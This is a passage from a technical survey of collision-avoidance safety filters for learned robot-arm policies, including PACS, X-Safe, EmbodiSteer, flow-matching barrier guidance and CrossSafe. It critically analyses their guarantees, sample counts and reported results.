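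A person's hand may keep moving after the arm has stopped. PACS counts contact with a stationary arm as safe, so the arm doesn't have to retreat from the hand, which the CBF filter could not do fast enough. For tasks that require contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, PACS instead limits the arm's kinetic energy wherever it might touch the person. The limits are 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the arm could trap, and 0.001 joules near the eye. If 3 kg of the arm's mass takes part in the impact, these correspond to speeds of 42, 10 and 2.6 cm/s.

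The proof assumes that:

- the arm starts in a safe state and follows its trajectory with a known maximum error;
- the errors and delay of the position and velocity measurements have known limits;
- no object moves or accelerates faster than the filter assumes.

A person who reaches in faster than the assumed speed is outside the guarantee. So is an object that the sensors do not report.

Römer and colleagues tested PACS in simulation on three tasks while a ball moved across the table. Each value in the results table is an average over the three tasks, with 100 trials per task.

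| Controller | Task success |
|---|---|
| Gripper commands, no filter | 91% |
| PACS trajectory, filter off | 70% |
| PACS, contact only at standstill | 69% |
| PACS, contact with limited energy | 72% |
| CBF filter | 4% |

Braking had almost no effect on success, which was about 70 percent with the filter on or off. An earlier step, converting gripper commands into joint trajectories, did reduce success. On the hardest task, this conversion alone lowered it from 74 to 34 percent, a drop the team attributes to small inaccuracies. Engineers who add such a filter to a policy that outputs gripper commands should therefore first test the conversion with the filter off.

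Planning a single trajectory through the whole chunk of actions also raised PACS's success rate. A version that planned a separate trajectory for each action succeeded in only 41 to 44 percent of trials.

The CBF result of 4 percent is surprisingly poor. AEGIS and the other CBF filters in the previous sections preserved most of a policy's success, so the result reflects this baseline and the moving ball more than CBFs in general. The gap was smaller on a physical Franka FR3, which had to sort blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. The arm succeeded in 80 percent of 30 trials with PACS and in 43 percent with the CBF filter. Plots of the gripper's path show that the CBF filter often pushed the arm into regions that the demonstrations did not cover.

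The team also tested the FR3 on taking blocks from a moving hand and on putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They used Diffusion Policy for all three tasks and also tried SmolVLA, a small VLA, on the handover. Average success was 79 percent without PACS and 80 percent with it. The arm never violated the safety rule with PACS, but without it the arm did so in every trial and in 56 percent of time steps. A violation means that the arm was moving too fast to rule out a harmful contact, so the 56 percent is not a collision rate.

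PACS is less useful against fixed obstacles such as shelves. If the policy's path leads the elbow into a shelf, PACS stops the arm in front of it, but waiting doesn't help because the shelf won't move. Getting past it would require a new path, and Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work.

### Building a safe region around the current configuration

*Any-Body Guard* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) presents X-Safe, a filter meant to keep different robot arms from hitting fixed obstacles. X-Safe takes joint commands and looks for an almost collision-free region of configuration space around the arm's current configuration. It then shortens the policy's action to keep the arm inside that region.

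An engineer moves X-Safe to another arm by supplying a different robot model. The filter needs only a collision checker, a function that takes a configuration and returns whether the arm would touch itself or an obstacle. Beaudin and colleagues built theirs with the MuJoCo simulator from the robot's URDF file and a list of objects in the scene.

The search starts with a box that contains every configuration the arm may reach in one step. For a simulated Franka Panda, each joint could move by up to 0.015 radians in either direction. With the published settings, X-Safe draws 1,024 random configurations from the box. It adds a few more around the current configuration and the one the policy commands, then checks them all for collisions.

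If at most 1 percent of the random samples collide, X-Safe accepts the region. Otherwise, it trims the region. For a colliding sample, it searches along the line back to the current configuration by repeatedly halving the distance, and keeps the last collision-free point it finds. It places a plane through this point, perpendicular to the line, and discards everything beyond the plane. One plane often removes several colliding samples, so X-Safe handles the nearest ones first and skips those already removed. It then draws new samples from the remaining region and repeats the test, up to 12 times.

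The region is convex because the cuts are flat, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The region therefore contains the whole straight joint motion as well as its end point.

Next, X-Safe shortens the action. Let a be the commanded change in the joint angles, r_box the distance from the current configuration to the edge of the original box in the direction of a, and r_safe the distance to the edge of the safe region. If r_safe is smaller than r_box, the arm executes

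a_safe = (r_safe / r_box) a.

Suppose r_box is 0.015 radians and r_safe is 0.006 radians. X-Safe multiplies every action in this direction by 0.4, so an action of 0.010 becomes 0.004. An action of 0.005 becomes 0.002, although it would have stayed inside the region. Unlike a CBF filter, X-Safe also changes actions that are already safe. In return, the arm slows gradually as it approaches an obstacle and keeps the direction that the policy chose.

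If the region still fails the test after 12 rounds, X-Safe falls back to moving the arm towards the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region. This usually takes the arm away from the obstacle, but the guarantee does not apply because the arm is moving through a region that has just failed the test. RAIL and PACS, by contrast, check their fallbacks before the arm needs them.

### What the X-Safe guarantee covers

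The test comes from Werner, Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Algorithms for Growing Collision-Free Convex Polytopes in Robot Configuration Space*. If P is the region, their guarantee is

Pr[ (colliding volume of P) / (volume of P) > ε ] ≤ δ.

With X-Safe's published values of ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.005, the filter should have at most a 0.5 percent chance of accepting a region when more than 2 percent of it is in collision.

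This limits the share of the region's volume in which actions cause collisions. If the policy picked its actions uniformly at random from the region, it would also limit the chance that an action causes a collision. But a policy that reaches for a cup behind a box will keep choosing actions toward the box.

With seven joints, the difference can be large. Suppose turning any joint in its positive direction brings the elbow closer to a shelf, by the same amount for each joint, and 0.5 percent of the box's volume collides. A test with 1,024 random samples would accept this box about 98 percent of the time. Few samples collide because they rarely turn all seven joints the same way. But a policy may turn all the joints in the positive direction, and every action that turns them by more than about 55 percent of their limit ends in a collision. X-Safe's extra samples around the commanded configuration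 make the test less likely to miss these collisions, but the theorem does not account for those samples.

The guarantee also weakens with every action. Beaudin and colleagues add up the error probabilities for n actions and obtain a bound of nδ, which is 0.04 for a chunk of 8. After 200 actions the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The average episode on the Panda took 1,041 steps, which puts the bound above 5, so there is no guarantee for a whole episode even if every region passes its test.

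The published sample count raises a further problem. Werner and colleagues require

M ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (ετ²)

samples, where τ = 0.5 sets how strict the test is. With X-Safe's values, this is 2 · 5.298 / (0.02 · 0.25) ≈ 2,119, about twice the reported 1,024. The proof uses an exponential bound, so the logarithm has to be the natural one. With base-10 logarithms, the formula would give 921, and 1,024 would seem to be enough.

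Repeated testing requires even more samples, because every test is another chance to accept a bad region. To keep the total error below δ, Werner and colleagues allow the k-th test an error of 6δ/(π²k²). The first test then needs 2,319 samples and the twelfth needs 4,307.

This does not prove that the software drew too few test samples. The table of settings lists 1,024 as the "number of particles" but labels it M, the symbol used elsewhere in the paper for the number of test samples. *Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning* (Werner, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method that X-Safe adapts, treats the two as separate numbers and draws whichever is larger. An engineer should check the code to see how many samples enter the test.

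If the number really is 1,024, the guarantee is weaker than stated but still has some value. The theorem then limits the error probability to 7.7 percent per test instead of 0.5 percent, but this bound is conservative. By an exact binomial calculation, the chance of accepting a region that is 2 percent in collision is at most 0.8 percent for one test and at most 9.4 percent over twelve.

Both calculations assume that the samples are spread evenly over the region. X-Safe generates each sample by a random walk of six steps, which may be too few for an even spread in seven dimensions. The calculations also assume that the collision checker never labels a colliding configuration as free. If the URDF file omits a camera bracket, for example, the result is invalid no matter how many samples the filter draws.

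Werner and colleagues (2025) check their motion planner's final trajectory at closely spaced points, and if they find a collision, they cut it out of the region and plan again. X-Safe could protect the shortened action in the same way. Ten checks along the motion the arm is about to make would add little computation to the existing 1,024, and they would test the configurations that matter most.

### How X-Safe performed

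Beaudin and colleagues compared X-Safe with RAIL on the can task from the RAIL paper, using the same Diffusion Policy.

| Filter | Task success | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 24.7% |
| RAIL | 58.0% | 2.4% |
| X-Safe | 70.0% | 0.02% |

X-Safe had fewer collisions than RAIL and preserved more of the policy's success. The difference in collisions is the clearer result, because X-Safe succeeded in 35 of 50 episodes and RAIL in 29 of 50, a gap that could easily be chance. Jung and colleagues had reported no collisions and 68 percent success for RAIL on this task. Beaudin and colleagues used their published code and do not know whether RAIL's collisions come from a bug or from the method. They noticed that collisions happened mainly when a cereal box had fallen over before the start, which made the policy move erratically.

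Beaudin and colleagues also compare the 0.02 percent collision rate with the 2 percent they expect from the guarantee. Because the 2 percent refers to volume, the low collision rate is good evidence for the filter but does not test the theorem. The collision rate is also a share of time steps. Over the 50 episodes, 0.02 percent is about 10 of 52,000 steps, which could all be in one episode or in ten different ones. The paper does not report safe success.

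X-Safe changed the policy's action in 55 percent of steps, compared with 24 percent for RAIL, yet its episodes were shorter, averaging 1,041 steps against RAIL's 1,259. Many small reductions in speed apparently disturbed the task less than fewer full stops. When the team replaced the fallback with a simple stop, the arm got stuck, probably because a stopped arm stays where the region failed the test.

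On a physical xArm7, the team ran a pick-and-place policy five times with X-Safe and five times without. X-Safe had to keep the arm out of an obstacle that existed only in the simulator. The arm never entered the obstacle. It completed the task in four runs and got stuck in front of the obstacle in the fifth. Five runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to 45 percent. Runs with X-Safe averaged 169 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for the unfiltered policy, which had no obstacle to avoid. X-Safe took 0.2 seconds per action on average and 0.54 seconds at most, and the team had also set a low limit on the size of each action.

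The obstacle was virtual because a real one in the camera image confused the policy. When the team put a real obstacle of the same size on the table and ran the policy without X-Safe, all five runs failed. In three, the arm hit the obstacle and later did not release the object over the bin. In the other two, it did not pick the object up. The successful runs with the virtual obstacle therefore show that X-Safe can steer an arm around a known shape, but not that the same policy would finish its task with a real obstacle in view.

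The only test with a larger VLA used π0 to control a simulated two-armed Aloha robot that had to exchange two pots. Without X-Safe, π0 succeeded in 44 percent of 16 episodes and was in collision in 1.2 percent of time steps. X-Safe removed all the collisions, but success fell to zero, although the filter intervened in only 20 percent of steps. The robot typically grasped a pot and then got stuck. Beaudin and colleagues think small corrections added up until π0 was in situations it had not seen in training, and they suggest including the filter in training.

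## Steering the policy while it generates an action

X-Safe, like the other filters described so far, changes a command after the policy has finished generating it. If the policy builds its action chunks over several passes, software can instead correct a chunk between passes. The remaining passes then adjust the rest of the motion to fit the correction.

### How a chunk emerges from random numbers

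A diffusion policy learns to remove noise from recorded motions. During training, software mixes a demonstrated chunk A₀ with random numbers ε:

A_t = √ᾱ_t A₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The coefficient ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so A_t is close to the demonstration at small t and close to pure noise at large t. The network receives A_t, t and the camera images, and learns to predict ε. To generate a new chunk, the policy starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise in each pass:

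A_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) [A_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ] + σ_t z.

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction, α_t is ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}, and σ_t z is a little fresh noise. Faster variants use fewer passes and leave out σ_t z.

Flow matching, which π0 and π0.5 use, trains the network to predict a velocity instead. *See Less, Specify More* (2026) gives the training rule for π0.5. Software mixes a demonstrated chunk A with noise,

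x_t = tε + (1 − t)A,

and the network learns to predict v = ε − A, the direction from the demonstration to the noise. To generate a chunk, the policy starts with noise at t = 1 and moves against this velocity, typically in ten steps of x ← x − 0.1v.

### Why an early correction can change the route

Suppose the gripper passes 10 cm to the left of a table's centre line (−10) in half the demonstrations and 10 cm to the right (+10) in the other half. A new box blocks everything from −16 to +1. If the policy generates the left-hand path, a filter that makes the smallest change to the finished chunk moves the gripper 6 cm left to −16, rather than 11 cm right to +1. The nearest demonstrated path is then 6 cm away.

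Suppose software checks the chunk halfway through generation, when its value is still −2. The nearest free value is +1. An ideal flow-matching network moves every value right of the centre line to +10, so from +1 the remaining passes produce the right-hand path from the demonstrations, 9 cm clear of the box. If the software checks late, when the value has reached −9, the nearest free value is again −16.

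The benefit of steering depends on the demonstrations. If they all went left of the box, the remaining generation steps would pull the gripper back towards the box, and the last correction would leave the gripper at the box's edge, much as a filter would.

### How EmbodiSteer moves the arm and spares the gripper

EmbodiSteer, the method from Wang and colleagues, takes a diffusion policy that generates only gripper poses and adds the target robot's joints at run time. It keeps a list of 16 joint configurations, one for each action in the chunk. To start, it converts random gripper motions into small joint changes around the arm's current configuration. It then makes 16 passes, each with four steps:

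1. Forward kinematics converts every configuration into a gripper pose.
2. The unchanged policy removes some noise from these poses.
3. The damped pseudoinverse J⁺ converts each change of pose ξ into a joint change, q ← q + J⁺(q)ξ, of at most 0.5 radians per joint.
4. A small quadratic program moves any configuration that is too close to an obstacle.

Using the Jacobian avoids solving the full inverse kinematics in every pass. The result is a joint trajectory, which also fixes the elbow's position.

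The program in the fourth step finds the joint correction Δq that minimises

½ ΔqᵀHΔq, with H = JᵀWJ + λI,

subject to ∇h·Δq ≥ γ(d_safe − h).

In this formula h is the clearance of the whole arm, d_safe is a margin of 5 to 10 cm, and γ sets how much of the missing clearance the correction must restore. The first term of H penalises motion of the gripper and the second penalises motion of the joints. With the published weights W, tilting the gripper by 1.8 degrees costs as much as shifting it by 1 cm. If g is the gradient of h and b is the clearance to restore, the solution is

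Δq = b H⁻¹g / (gᵀH⁻¹g).

For example, the clearance of the two-joint arm from the CBF section changes by (0.2, 0.5) metres per radian, and its gripper height by (0.5, 0.2). The smallest joint correction that restores 3 cm of clearance is (0.021, 0.052) radians, which also raises the gripper by 2.1 cm. With λ = 0.01, EmbodiSteer's program gives (−0.026, 0.070) radians, which restores the same clearance but raises the gripper by only 1.3 mm.

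The constraint resembles the CBF condition, but it applies between passes, before the arm moves. It does not include the arm's speed or braking distance, so the safety theorem for CBFs does not apply to it.

### EmbodiSteer compared with other corrections

Wang and colleagues compared EmbodiSteer with three other ways to prevent collisions when using the same policies. They ran the comparison on the three simulated tasks and nine arms where unguided policies led to collisions in 57.6 percent of episodes.

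| Method | Task success | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the clearest of 16 generated chunks | 38.4% | 54.8% |
| Follow a collision-cost gradient in every pass | 30.1% | 33.5% |
| Correct the finished chunk once | 57.0% | 17.9% |
| EmbodiSteer | 64.2% | 11.5% |

Over three random seeds, EmbodiSteer averaged 63.3 percent success and 11.7 percent collisions, compared with 57.2 and 18.3 percent for correcting the finished chunk. The gap is therefore unlikely to be chance. However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of correcting during generation, because the later correction solves its linearised program only once, while EmbodiSteer solves one in every pass. A fairer baseline would repeat the correction on the finished chunk until the chunk stopped changing.

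Generating more candidates helped little. On the faucet task, choosing from 32 candidate chunks succeeded in 45.9 percent of episodes and took 11 seconds per chunk, while EmbodiSteer succeeded in 60.6 percent.

The cost gradient moves the joints in the direction that reduces a collision penalty fastest, regardless of how this moves the gripper. On the toast task, which tolerates a coarse gripper path, it cut collisions to 0.2 percent with 57.7 percent success. On the faucet task, which needs precise contact, success fell to 10.3 percent, far below the unguided policy, and 59.6 percent of episodes had a collision. None of the other gradient strengths Wang and colleagues tried balanced success and collisions as well as EmbodiSteer.

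The averages hide large differences between arms. On the faucet task, EmbodiSteer reduced the Panda's collision rate from 94 to 42 percent but left the Flexiv Rizon 4's unchanged at 88 percent.

In the hardware trials, the UR5 and the Panda put blocks into a cup, flowers into a vase and a banana into a cup. With EmbodiSteer, they touched an obstacle in 4 of 60 trials, two on each robot, and completed the task in 47. They therefore completed it without touching an obstacle in at least 43 trials, compared with at most two without guidance. In both simulation and hardware tests, the software received each obstacle's position and shape as a box, so neither test required it to detect obstacles.

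Generating one guided chunk takes 103 milliseconds on an RTX 4070 Ti SUPER graphics card, including 47 milliseconds for the policy's own networks. In a separate test, a chunk took 254 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, which is normally the faster card, so engineers should measure the speed on the computer that will run the robot. The physical arms executed 6 actions at 10 per second before switching to a new chunk, so the guidance could respond to a moved obstacle only every 0.6 seconds.

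### Where the guidance can miss a collision

Wang and colleagues state that EmbodiSteer does not guarantee collision-free motion. The program assumes that clearance changes in proportion to changes in the joint angles, which holds only for small movements. EmbodiSteer also limits each correction to 0.1 radians per joint. If only one joint can move a link away from a shelf, at 0.3 metres per radian, one pass can restore at most 3 cm. Later passes can add more, but nothing corrects a shortfall left after the last one. The guidance also acts only inside the safety margin, so it cannot plan a detour far ahead.

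The way EmbodiSteer calculates clearance adds a risk of its own. It represents the arm with spheres and combines the four smallest sphere clearances d_j into

h = d_min − (1/20) ln[¼ Σ exp(−20(d_j − d_min))],

with distances in metres. This smooths the gradient, but h is never smaller than the true minimum and can exceed it by up to 6.9 cm. If one sphere is 3 cm from a box and the next three are 8 cm away, h is 6.2 cm. With a 5 cm margin, EmbodiSteer would then make no correction, although the closest sphere is already 2 cm inside the margin. The soft minimum in WBAG errs in the safe direction. An engineer could get the same effect here by removing the factor ¼.

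Errors in the obstacle's position can also cause collisions. When Wang and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 mm to the position and size of the boxes, and 3 degrees to their orientation, the collision rate on the coffee task rose from 2.8 to 4.4 percent. With a standard deviation of 10 mm, it rose to 6.8 percent.

EmbodiSteer corrects the 16 configurations independently, so neighbouring ones can move by different amounts. In five of six combinations of task and robot, the corrections changed the size of the larger joint steps by at most 1.6 percent. But for the UR5 on the coffee task, the largest change from one joint step to the next was 4.6 times as large with the corrections as without them. The controller therefore still needs its own limits on speed and acceleration.

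### When to start correcting

In the first passes, the unfinished chunk is mostly noise, so it predicts the arm's motion poorly. EmbodiSteer therefore sets γ close to zero for the first four of its 16 passes, raises it over the next two, and keeps it near 1 for the last ten. This schedule avoids corrections that later passes would undo, but it gives up some of the chance to change the route early.

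With γ fixed at 1 throughout, success on the coffee task was 46.2 percent instead of 57.2, with the same collision rate. Success on the other two tasks was only 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points lower. Even the difference on the coffee task may have a cause other than γ. When Wang and colleagues varied λ on that task, the default of 0.01 gave 57.2 percent success, while seven other values between 0 and 1, including the nearest on either side, all gave 42 to 47 percent. A smooth penalty should not produce such an isolated peak, and three runs with the default agree too closely for chance to explain it. Some other difference between the default runs and the rest could account for both the peak and the apparent effect of γ.

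In *SafeFlowMatcher*, Yang, Jang and Han (2025) argue against constraining the early passes. The robot never executes those intermediate paths, and pushing their points out of obstacles can leave some points stuck at an obstacle's edge while the rest move on. In a simulated maze, three versions that constrained every pass produced paths with such breaks in 12, 41 and 100 percent of trials. SafeFlowMatcher first generates a rough path without constraints, usually in one pass, and then corrects it. Its paths had no breaks in 100 trials.

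The evidence for robot arms is weaker. In a simulated block-stacking task, SafeFlowMatcher scored 0.76 and a version with constraints in every pass scored 0.73, a difference smaller than the spread between trials. SafeFlowMatcher's safety proof covers the points along the path, but not the body of an arm or the motion between two points. The method also generates a path before correcting it, so the route is largely settled when the correction starts.

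Software can also estimate the finished chunk during generation and apply the constraint to that estimate. For flow matching the estimate is

 = x_t − t v.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, steer the policy to join a new chunk of actions smoothly to the one the robot is already executing. Their method, FreeBar, computes the correction directly from the difference between the two chunks. It needed over 45 percent less time per chunk than an earlier method that calculates gradients through the policy network. FreeBar does not avoid obstacles, but its speed is a reason to avoid such gradients in collision guidance too, as EmbodiSteer already does.

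Planning further ahead can also be slow. *AegisFlow* (2026) considers all the remaining generation steps when steering a flow-matching planner, and reports 44 seconds per maze path, compared with about 4 seconds for SafeFlowMatcher.

### Barrier constraints in flow-matching VLAs

Earlier work such as *Safe Flow Matching* (2025) built barrier functions into flow-matching motion planners. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, apply the idea to π0.5, which generates ten actions in ten passes. After each pass, their software adds up the commanded gripper movements to predict ten future gripper positions. It then requires

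B_j ≥ 0.1 B_{j−1},

where B_j is the gripper's clearance at step j, minus a 1 cm margin. If a step violates this, a solver finds the smallest change to the ten movements that satisfies every constraint, and the next pass starts from the corrected chunk.

Because the constraint covers the whole chunk, the correction can begin early. If the gripper has to be 4 cm further left at step 8, the smallest change adds 5 mm of leftward motion to each of the first eight actions. A filter that checks one action at a time has to make most of that shift near the obstacle.

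On SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues report a collision rate of 17.2 percent and task success of 81.6 percent, compared with 22.1 and 68.1 percent for AEGIS. On the long tasks, success was 76.8 percent, against 43.8 percent for AEGIS. But the AEGIS averages match those Hu and colleagues published for a system that had to find the obstacle in camera images, while English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator. Better obstacle data could therefore explain part of the improvement. Episodes also took longer, averaging 300 steps instead of 262.

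This method protects only the gripper, which it models as an ellipsoid. In one task, where the obstacle forces the arm to bend unusually far, its success rate was 70 percent, compared with 88 percent for AEGIS. English and colleagues attribute this result partly to collisions of the arm, which the method does not model.

Their distance formula can also overestimate the gripper's clearance, because it measures along the line between the gripper's centre and the obstacle's. For example, a cross-section of the gripper might have half-widths of 6 and 12 cm, with an obstacle centred 8 cm from the gripper's centre along the short axis and 10 cm along the long one. The formula puts the obstacle's centre 4.7 cm from the gripper's surface, but the true distance is 4.0 cm, so the error takes up more than half of the 1 cm margin.

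*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* combines the constraints for a whole action chunk into one smooth barrier and enforces it while π0 generates the chunk. The same program can limit joint speeds and reduce jerky motion. The demonstrations use a plane that the gripper must not cross and a sphere that the "robot frame" must stay outside, so they do not show that the method protects every link.

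In more than 150 trials on a physical SO-101 arm, the method stayed within its safety limits every time. Unmodified π0 did so in 15 percent of trials, and a baseline labelled "E2E CBF" in 68 percent. Task success was 77 percent with the method and 75 percent without it. The published success rate of 77.41 percent is consistent with 24 successes in 31 trials, or a multiple of those numbers. If there were only 31 trials, a perfect safety record would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 9 percent. The stated guarantee covers the chunk during generation, so it protects the real arm only to the extent that the arm follows the chunk and the constraint describes the obstacle correctly.

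All these constraints require a differentiable distance. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) instead learns a safeguard from yes-or-no answers about whether a motion is feasible. This approach could suit an engineer who has only a collision checker like the one in X-Safe.

### Guidance from the robot's own controller

A robot may be unable to follow a gripper path even if the path is clear of obstacles. *UMI-on-Air* (Gupta, Guo et al., 2025) addresses this problem for policies trained with a hand-held gripper and deployed on flying robots with arms. The method calculates how far the robot would stray from each proposed path and uses the result to steer the diffusion policy.

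For a fixed arm, the software converts each gripper target into joint angles, limits the joint movement to what the motors can achieve in one step, and computes the gripper pose that results. The tracking cost L adds up the squared differences between these poses and the targets. For a flying robot, L comes from a model predictive controller, which optimises the predicted motion of the drone and its arm together. Before each pass, the software changes the unfinished path a by

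a ← a − λω∇L(a),

where λ sets the overall strength and ω grows from pass to pass. Given the same camera image, the method shifted the paths of a fixed UR10e arm upwards, away from singularities, and those of the flying robot downwards.

In simulation, the method helped the UR10e only a little because that arm already followed the policy well. For the flying robot, Gupta and colleagues report that task success rose by an average of over 9 percent in calm conditions and over 20 percent with disturbances that moved it by about 3 cm. Setting λ too high made the motions overcautious and unlike the demonstrations.

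On hardware, the flying robot inserted a peg in 5 of 5 trials, harvested a lemon in 4 of 5 and installed a light bulb in 3 of 3. The policy ran about 1.5 times per second, while the controller ran 50 times per second.

UMI-on-Air uses a model of the robot's full motion, but its tracking cost L does not account for obstacles, so L is zero for any path the arm can follow exactly, even one that runs into a shelf. In another test, in a new environment, the peg task succeeded in 4 of 5 trials, and the one failure was a collision with the enclosure around the hole. An engineer could add a collision penalty to L, but the faucet results with plain cost gradients suggest that the gripper's path would then need protection too, as in EmbodiSteer's program.

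## Training one learned filter for several robots

The filters described so far compute what is safe while the robot moves. A neural network can instead learn beforehand which motions lead to collisions. Tabbara and colleagues trained such a filter, CrossSafe, on several robots at once and tested whether it also protects a robot that was not in its training data.

### The worst clearance still to come

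Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability assigns each state s a value V(s), the smallest clearance the robot will have from now on if it follows the best possible avoidance policy. If V(s) is negative, a collision is unavoidable, even if the current clearance h(s) is still positive. The value satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = min{ h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a.

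Suppose a forearm near a shelf has three possible states. In state A, it is 8 cm from the shelf and can wait there or swing into state B. In B, it is 3 cm away but moving too fast to stop, so every action leads to state C, where it is 2 cm inside the shelf and stays there. Then V(C) = −2 cm and V(B) = min{3, −2} = −2 cm, so B is unsafe even though the arm has not touched anything yet. V(A) is 8 cm because the arm can wait. A filter should therefore block the swing from A to B.

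The equation alone does not settle V(A). Waiting leads back to A, so any number from −2 to 8 satisfies it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a discounted version that has only one solution:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min{ h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives less weight to collisions further in the future. The forearm that moves at 1 m/s and needs 10 cm to stop will end up 1 cm inside the wall if it starts full braking 9 cm away. With 25 steps per second and γ = 0.98, the discounted value of this state is −0.6 cm, so a filter that switches at zero correctly treats it as unsafe. With γ = 0.9, the setting in CrossSafe, the value is +1.0 cm, and the same filter would intervene too late. The filter for an arm that needs several control steps to stop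 should use a higher γ or a positive threshold.

For a small system, software can compute V on a grid of states. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. The joint angles and velocities of a seven-joint arm alone make up 14. With 20 grid points per dimension, a five-dimensional grid has 3.2 million states, and a 14-dimensional grid has about 1.6 billion billion. For arms, researchers therefore train a network to approximate V.

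### Learning the value from camera images

A real robot also cannot directly observe the full state of the scene. A latent safety filter instead uses a latent state, a list of numbers that a network produces by compressing the camera images and joint measurements. *AnySafe* (2025) defines such a filter as a value function, which measures how close the robot is to an unavoidable failure, and a policy that steers the robot away from such failures.

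Nakamura and colleagues introduced the approach for failures that are hard to describe geometrically, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. They first train a world model, a network that predicts how the latent state changes when the robot acts. A second network learns from labelled images which latent states are failures. The value function and the avoidance policy then train on motions that the world model predicts, which avoids many further failures on the real robot.

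In one simulation, the arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The value function became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the failure network detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. The filter raised safe success from 64 to 80 percent. On a real Franka arm, it reduced spills from a policy designed to be careless by 63.6 percent, which corresponds to 4 spills instead of 11 in 15 runs per version.

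The same work shows how the filter depends on its training data. On a simulated car, for which the exact value is known, the learned policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible. But when the training data contained no right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a collision. A filter trained on one robot could similarly be wrong about which collisions another robot can avoid.

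### How CrossSafe represents different arms

CrossSafe gives the network a description of each robot's body. It uses the encoders of HoloBrain-0, a VLA, with their weights unchanged. The encoders turn images from three depth cameras into 1,200 scene tokens. Each token is a list of 256 numbers that describes one image patch, and each has a position in space. The encoders also produce one token for each moving link, counting each gripper as a single link. Two six-joint arms have 14 link tokens and two seven-joint arms have 16, and the same network can process either number.

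HoloBrain-0's link tokens contain no velocities, so CrossSafe adds 16 numbers to each, calculated from the URDF file and the joint measurements. These numbers describe the link's position relative to the arm's base (divided by the arm's reach), its orientation and velocity in space, its place in the chain of links, which arm it belongs to and how far the gripper is open. Joint velocities would be a poor substitute for link velocities, because the same joint velocity moves the elbow of a longer arm faster.

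Each link token then collects information from the scene through attention. The weight of scene patch j for link i is proportional to

exp[ qᵢ·kⱼ/√C + f(log dᵢⱼ, r̂ᵢⱼ) ].

The first term measures how well the learned feature vectors qᵢ and kⱼ match, where C is the length of each vector. The second term is a learned adjustment for the distance dᵢⱼ and direction r̂ᵢⱼ from the link to the patch. For example, if training produced f = −log d, a patch 5 cm from the elbow would get ten times the weight of an equally well-matched patch 50 cm away.

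A network called the critic scores the proposed joint motion a. For each link, it uses the Jacobian to predict the displacement Jᵢa and repeats the attention step with the link in its new position. It then scores each link and combines the scores into a single score Q using WBAG's soft minimum, with 0.4 in place of 1/β.

If Q is zero or more, the robot executes the proposed motion. If Q is negative, a second network, the safe policy, replaces the motion of both arms for that step, while the original controller still controls the grippers. The safe policy outputs a change for every joint, so it can move an elbow aside while the gripper stays still.

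As in WBAG, the soft minimum falls as the number of links grows. If all links have equal scores, going from 14 links to 16 lowers it by 0.05. If the scores are in metres, the filter is 5 cm more cautious on a seven-joint robot for a reason unrelated to the robot's geometry.

Tabbara and colleagues trained the critic and the safe policy in simulation using reinforcement learning with the discounted Bellman equation. The clearance h was the distance between a box around the obstacle and spheres around the arms and any held object. Each model trained for two days on one graphics card, first on recorded motions and then also on new episodes in which the filter was usually active.

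### Results on familiar and new robots

The tests used five two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls and placing bread in a basket. A drinks box stood between where the robot picked up an object and where it put it down. The researchers trained five models, leaving out a different robot each time, and ran 50 episodes for every combination of model, robot and task. Each cell below gives the collision rate followed by task success, averaged over the tasks.

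| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this robot | Robot left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% / 24.0% | 13.3% / 2.2% | 44.4% / 4.0% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% / 32.8% | 42.5% / 27.9% | 40.0% / 30.0% |
| Piper | 51.6% / 26.8% | 29.3% / 22.6% | 56.0% / 29.2% |
| Franka Panda | 66.0% / 40.4% | 57.1% / 28.0% | 60.4% / 45.2% |
| UR5 | 61.2% / 37.2% | 56.9% / 37.6% | 48.4% / 38.8% |
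| Average | 64.1% / 32.2% | 39.8% / 23.7% | 49.8% / 29.4% |

The filter reduced collisions on average, including on robots it had not trained on, but half of the episodes with a new robot still had a collision. Much of the improvement on the training robots came from the Aloha, where the filter also prevented almost all tasks from succeeding. Excluding the Aloha, the filter lowered the collision rate on the training robots from 63.5 to 46.5 percent and the success rate from 34.3 to 29.0 percent. These success rates include episodes where the robot completed the task but had a collision.

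When the Piper was left out of training, the filter raised its collision rate from 51.6 to 56.0 percent, whereas models trained on the Piper lowered it to 29.3 percent. The ARX and the UR5 had fewer collisions when left out of training than when included. Each left-out result comes from a single trained model, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training. An engineer cannot assume that the average improvement will carry over to a new robot.

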